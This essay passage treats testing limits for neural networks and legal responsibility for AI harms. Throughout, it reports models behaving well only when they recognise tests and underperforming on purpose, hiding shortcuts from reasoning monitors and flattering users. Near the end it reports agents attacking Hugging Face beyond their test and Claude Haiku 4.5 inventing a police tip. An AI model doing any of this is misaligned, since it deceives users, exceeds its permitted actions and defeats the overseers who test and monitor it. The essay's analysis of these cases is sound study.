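They can also check it for infinitely many pictures at once. One of Albarghouthi's small networks outputs 2*x* + 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Suppose *x* is the brightness of a single pixel and any output above 2.5 means "cat". Every brightness from 0.9 to 1.1 then gives an output between 2.8 and 3.2, so the answer is "cat" throughout that range.

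In a larger network, a verification program carries such ranges from layer to layer, but they can become wider than the true ranges. For example, if two units both output *x*, the difference between them is always 0. If the program stores only that each output lies between 0.9 and 1.1, it calculates that the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The proof may then fail even though the network has the property. More exact methods avoid this but take much longer on large networks.

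A robust network can also be useless, since one that answers "cat" for every picture passes the robustness check for any *r*. Proofs of this kind can rule out particular faults but can't establish that the network does its job. They also work best where people can define "small change" and "bad state" in numbers. An engineer can state formally that a language model must never output a certain password, but not that it must never flatter anyone.

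### Testing a sample

When nobody can write the full specification, developers test the network on a sample of inputs and have people or other models judge the answers. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned in 1970 that tests can reveal bugs but can't prove that a program has none, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs.

Tests can still put an upper limit on how common a fault is likely to be. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each request, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it passes them all, we can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent. To lower the limit to one in a million, developers would need about three million clean tests. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each made one request a week, a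 fault that appeared once in a million requests would affect about 500 of them every week.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The misaligned models of Dubiński and colleagues would have passed thousands of ordinary questions and failed one about a fishing trip. OpenAI ran many tests before the GPT-4o release, but none measured flattery, and adding more mathematics problems would not have revealed it.

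Models that recognise tests weaken the assumption further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to behave well when it recognised a test. Suppose a model always does this, and that it recognises 90 per cent of its tests but rarely suspects a test in ordinary use. Only the other 10 per cent of tests would be informative, so a thousand tests without misbehaviour would count as 100, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 3 per cent.

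More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Developers can make tests more realistic, or suppress the activity in the model associated with recognising them, as Anthropic did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" as a separate topic in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, where a model that deliberately did badly would look less dangerous than it is.

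Ordinary programs can be written to cheat on tests too. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. Training can produce similar behaviour in a language model without any engineer writing it, so reading the training code would not reveal it.

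### Experiments before and after release

A software test is like an experiment on the hypothesis that a program is correct, except that when the test fails, engineers repair the program instead of revising the hypothesis. Developers of trained networks often need to repair the network and also revise their hypotheses about it. Betley and colleagues studied their insecure-code model to find out what the training had done to it, not to repair it, and their findings changed what researchers expected of other models.

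If training discovers solutions that recur from one network to another, researchers can use faults found in earlier networks to decide what to test in a new one. For example, if earlier networks learned to seek red things instead of doors, researchers might suspect that the new one has too, and test it in a maze with blue doors. Such experiments are efficient because they concentrate on faults that training is known to produce, but they are little help with faults that haven't appeared before.

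If networks are grown, developers should also let people test them without knowing in advance what to look for. The philosopher Viola Schiaffonati calls such experiments "explorative", because engineers try out an artefact in its environment to see what it can do, not to test a theory. Computer scientists used them long before language models. Experts at OpenAI talked to each new model, which they informally called a "vibe check". Their unease about the GPT-4o update was the most accurate warning OpenAI received, although some worried more about tone than flattery. Such impressions are hard to reproduce, and a company can easily discount them when its measurements look good. OpenAI now intends to give them more weight and to let some users try models earlier in testing.

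Monitoring after release covers uses that nobody anticipated. OpenAI finished distributing the update on a Friday and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Restoring the old version took about another 24 hours. Monitoring worked because the fault was common, users could see it, and the earlier weights were still available. It would work less well for an action that can't be undone or for a rare fault that its victims don't notice. Even in this case, users received flattering answers for several days before the rollback, some about their health or state of mind.

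Much of the monitoring of models that act on their own consists of reading their written reasoning. In Google's run, the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent at the end. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have missed the unmentioned ones. Developers who rely on such a monitor therefore have to keep checking it against other evidence, such as the solutions themselves, where shortcuts had become more common.

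## Who answers for behaviour that nobody wrote

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but restoring the old weights did not help users who had already acted on the withdrawn version's advice. After a harm like this, somebody may have to explain what happened, pay for the damage or face punishment. But nobody wrote the behaviour, and the developers may not have foreseen it.

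### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. Manufacturers hand over control of a machine by telling users how it will behave. Everyone knows how a candle works, for example, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

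Matthias thought learning machines disrupt this arrangement. He imagined a lift that learns how people move around an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building and that nobody could have predicted the delay. In his other examples, a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain drives into a hole, a program for diagnosing lung cancer tells healthy people they are ill, and a robot pet learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

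His argument has three premises, and he takes it for granted that the machine can't be responsible in anyone's place:

- people are responsible only for what they can predict and control
- nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular case
- society will go on using learning machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work

If all this is true, there will be some harm that nobody is responsible for. Matthias describes programmers changing from coders into creators of "software organisms", so his argument is an early version of the view that networks are grown.

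Most of the machines Matthias discussed kept learning while people used them. Developers of language models usually fix the weights before release, so they can test the same network that people will use. This makes its behaviour easier to predict than Matthias assumed, although the network can still behave unexpectedly in situations that the tests didn't cover. He also pointed out that a software agent acts out of its creator's sight, and that the creator might not learn of a fault until much later. This point is more important now than it was in 2004, because language models also work as agents.

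### Choosing to run an unpredictable machine

A driver who sets off blindfolded can't predict which car they will hit, but is responsible for the collision because they chose to drive blindfolded. Similarly, developers choose to release or run a network whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Matthias considered this reply in a footnote. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safer lift to sell.

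Who controlled the lift when it failed is a separate question. Someone injured by a machine may care more about who exposed them to the risk. Matthias's answer is stronger when the developers gave a clear warning, took every reasonable precaution and had no safer alternative. Going ahead may then have been justified, and it would be unfair to blame them for the harm that followed.

Developers can also control a risk without predicting each event. Matthias rejected statistical predictions as an answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people are often responsible for a rate of failure. If an agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, developers who run it on 50,000 tasks should expect about five harmful actions. The chance of none is 0.7 per cent (0.9999^50,000). They can't say which tasks will go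 wrong, but they can limit the agent's access, watch it more closely or run fewer tasks.

Matthias deliberately discussed moral and legal responsibility together, including the duty to pay. Philosophers have since separated several kinds of responsibility, each with its own conditions. To blame someone, we normally need to show that they meant harm or were careless. A company that is not to blame can still owe people an explanation, have a duty to prevent a repetition, or have to pay. The lift manufacturer, for example, might owe the executive an apology and the building's owner a repair without deserving blame for the delay.

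Matthias's argument is therefore strongest when applied to blame. If careful developers train a network and it still does something nobody expected, there may be nobody to blame for that action. Explaining the action is a separate problem. Developers can usually explain why they trained and ran the network, but with present methods they often can't explain why it did what it did.

### Products, animals, drugs and hazards

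Courts already deal with products, animals, drugs and natural hazards, and each resembles a trained network in some way. The rules vary between countries, but the usual rules for these four categories differ in what a victim must prove and who pays.

| Comparison | What the victim must usually prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | The manufacturer, even if it was careful |
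| Dangerous animal | The animal caused the harm and, for some tame animals, its keeper knew it was dangerous | The keeper |
| Drug | In California, the company failed to warn of a risk that it knew of or could have known of | The company if the warning was inadequate, otherwise the patient |
| Natural hazard | The person in control of the land knew or should have known of the danger and did too little about it | That person if they were careless, otherwise the victim |

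Comparing a trained network to a product suits the view that networks are programmed, since it focuses on a design and the company behind it. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that none of its engineers intended or noticed, so the comparison can still apply to faults that nobody wrote.

People who think networks are grown may prefer to compare developers to keepers of animals. Under traditional English and American law, the keeper of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. But because the keeper pays rather than the breeder, the same rule for AI could move the cost from the developer to a small business that runs the developer's model and knows far less about it. Genetically engineered organisms may be a closer comparison, because people alter them deliberately without controlling everything they do. In the preamble to its 2024 directive on product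 liability, the European Union mentions national laws that make operators strictly liable for damage from such organisms, and leaves those laws in place.

The comparison with drug companies suits the view that networks are discovered. California's Supreme Court held in 1988 that drug companies are not strictly liable for how they design prescription drugs, partly because it feared that such liability would delay useful medicines. After the thalidomide scandal, however, Germany made drug companies pay for certain serious injuries even without proof of carelessness.

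The law on natural hazards is the least demanding. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall tree on an Australian farm. The owner cut the tree down but left it burning, and the wind later carried the fire to the neighbours' land. The judges held him liable because he knew about the danger and could easily have put the fire out. The tree would have caught fire without him, but a network exists only because its developers trained it.

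### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

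The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that day, and the 1985 law still covers only those marketed before it, so neither would have covered a product that went on the market on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

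Under these rules, the manufacturer in Matthias's example would find it harder to blame the lift's own learning. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software still within its control, for example because it can supply updates.

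But the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and the claimant must be a person rather than a company, so it would help the victims in only some of Matthias's examples.

| Example | Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rover drives into a hole | Loss of the rover | No, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself |
| Lift delays an executive | Lost business | No, because this is not injury, damage to property or loss of data |
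| Program wrongly diagnoses cancer | Distress or unnecessary treatment | Yes, if it causes physical injury or a medically recognised psychological harm |
| Robot pet injures a child | Physical injury | Yes |

Even where the directive covers the harm, the maker is liable only if the product is defective. The diagnostic program's makers had accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. A judge might decide that a program can raise some false alarms and still provide the safety patients are entitled to expect.

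Proving a defect in a network with billions of weights could be very expensive, so the European Union has eased the burden of proof. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions, but a developer that can't explain its own network may find this hard.

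Manufacturers have one defence that depends on knowledge, which is to prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. EU countries may remove this defence for some products. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the manufacturer didn't and experts didn't expect it. Few experts predicted that training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis, for example, but a developer could have discovered this by asking the finished model some ordinary questions. The defence would be more plausible for a model that misbehaved only when someone mentioned a fishing trip, if no known method of testing could have found the trigger.

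Fault-based claims against developers still depend on each country's law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in February 2025, according to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates developers and users of AI but doesn't compensate victims. Many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For instance, a system for screening job applicants normally counts as high-risk, and its provider must manage the risks of that use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

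This works like an ordinary specification. The provider states what the system is for, and regulators judge the system by that statement. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, because developers train the model before anyone has decided on most of its uses. The Act therefore gives these developers other duties, including documenting how they trained and tested the model, publishing a summary of the training data, and informing companies that build on the model. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

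These duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers who break them followed a year later. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

A breach can also help someone claiming compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Regulators can thus set a standard for behaviour that the developers never specified.

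### California's ban on blaming the machine

California law no longer allows one argument for the responsibility gap to be used as a defence. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

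The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument, so lawmakers were acting pre-emptively. Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

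Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might read AB 316 as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version allows defendants to present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the fault. A developer can no longer argue that the AI system is responsible, but can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The bill therefore leaves Matthias's argument about prediction to the courts.

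### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the company over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents were running on experimental models in a test of their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face reported that they had accessed five customers' datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

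The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue, because OpenAI decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew these models behaved unpredictably, removed, for the tests, protections that its public models have, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

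Matthias would see unpredictability as a reason not to hold the developers responsible, but California presents OpenAI's knowledge of it as part of the case against the company. The two positions can be consistent because they concern different predictions. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face in July, but able to predict that some of them would eventually attack somebody. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had evidence that such failures were fairly common, although incidents after July would not show what it knew before the attack.

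In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI took misalignment seriously, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards.

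If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. And American courts don't always accept common practice as an excuse. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry them.

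That dispute was about carelessness, whereas California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and the profits could matter much more. In a press release about the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Matthias, by contrast, expected society to share the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault.

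AB 316 will probably make it harder for OpenAI to blame the agents' autonomy, but the rule applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face. European product law would not fit the case well either, because it compensates individuals and mainly covers products that companies have put on the market. OpenAI had not released these models, so the relevant decision in this dispute is the decision to run them.

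### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of those pages was on a police website that asks the public for information. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's comment that the website contained no description of the killer. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) confirms that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

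Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic says these instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the fault was partly in what people wrote. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still classes the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted. Inventing a sighting is also dishonest, so it was an error by the standards Anthropic sets for Claude, even if the task's instructions allowed form submissions.

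The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

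Anthropic said this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and began changing its training. It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

A person who did the same thing might have committed a crime, because in Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so probably no person had the knowledge that the offence requires. Matthias described this kind of gap, but here it concerns only guilt for the lie. Anthropic chose the task, wrote the instructions, gave the model access to real websites and kept logs that it did not check soon enough. The police complaint was about the delay, and Anthropic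 can answer for that without anyone explaining why the model invented a witness.

### Where the description of a network matters

Calling a network programmed, grown or discovered makes little difference to strict liability. A child injured by a defective robot pet has the same claim whether engineers programmed its gallop or the robot learned it. In *Emotional Perception*, the UK Supreme Court called a neural network a program without having to decide who was responsible for what it did.

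The description has more influence on arguments about foreseeability, where the word "grown" can hurt developers, although its critics worry that it excuses them. When Dario Amodei writes that developers can't reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour, for example, a claimant can quote this as evidence that Anthropic knew about the risk. Developers who insist that a network is an ordinary program would instead have to explain why they didn't find the fault.

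Claimants can use either description. California bases much of its case on OpenAI's knowledge that its models are unpredictable. By contrast, lawyers for Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI over harm he attributes to ChatGPT, call that harm "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices" rather than a glitch in the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) claims both strict liability and negligence, so the case could succeed even if the court finds that OpenAI was careful. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports a similar combination in Florida's lawsuit.

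Defect claims depend most directly on what developers specified. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court distinguished manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what the manufacturer intended or from other units of the same product. It has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

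The flattering GPT-4o is hard to classify as either a design defect or a manufacturing defect. Its copies were all alike, which suggests a design defect, but it also departed from the Model Spec, and so from what its manufacturer intended. If a court treated the Model Spec as the intended design, a claimant could establish a manufacturing defect by showing that the model departed from it, without arguing about whether a safer model was possible. Companies that publish precise specifications would then be easier to sue than companies that publish vague ones, so their lawyers might advise them to publish less detail.
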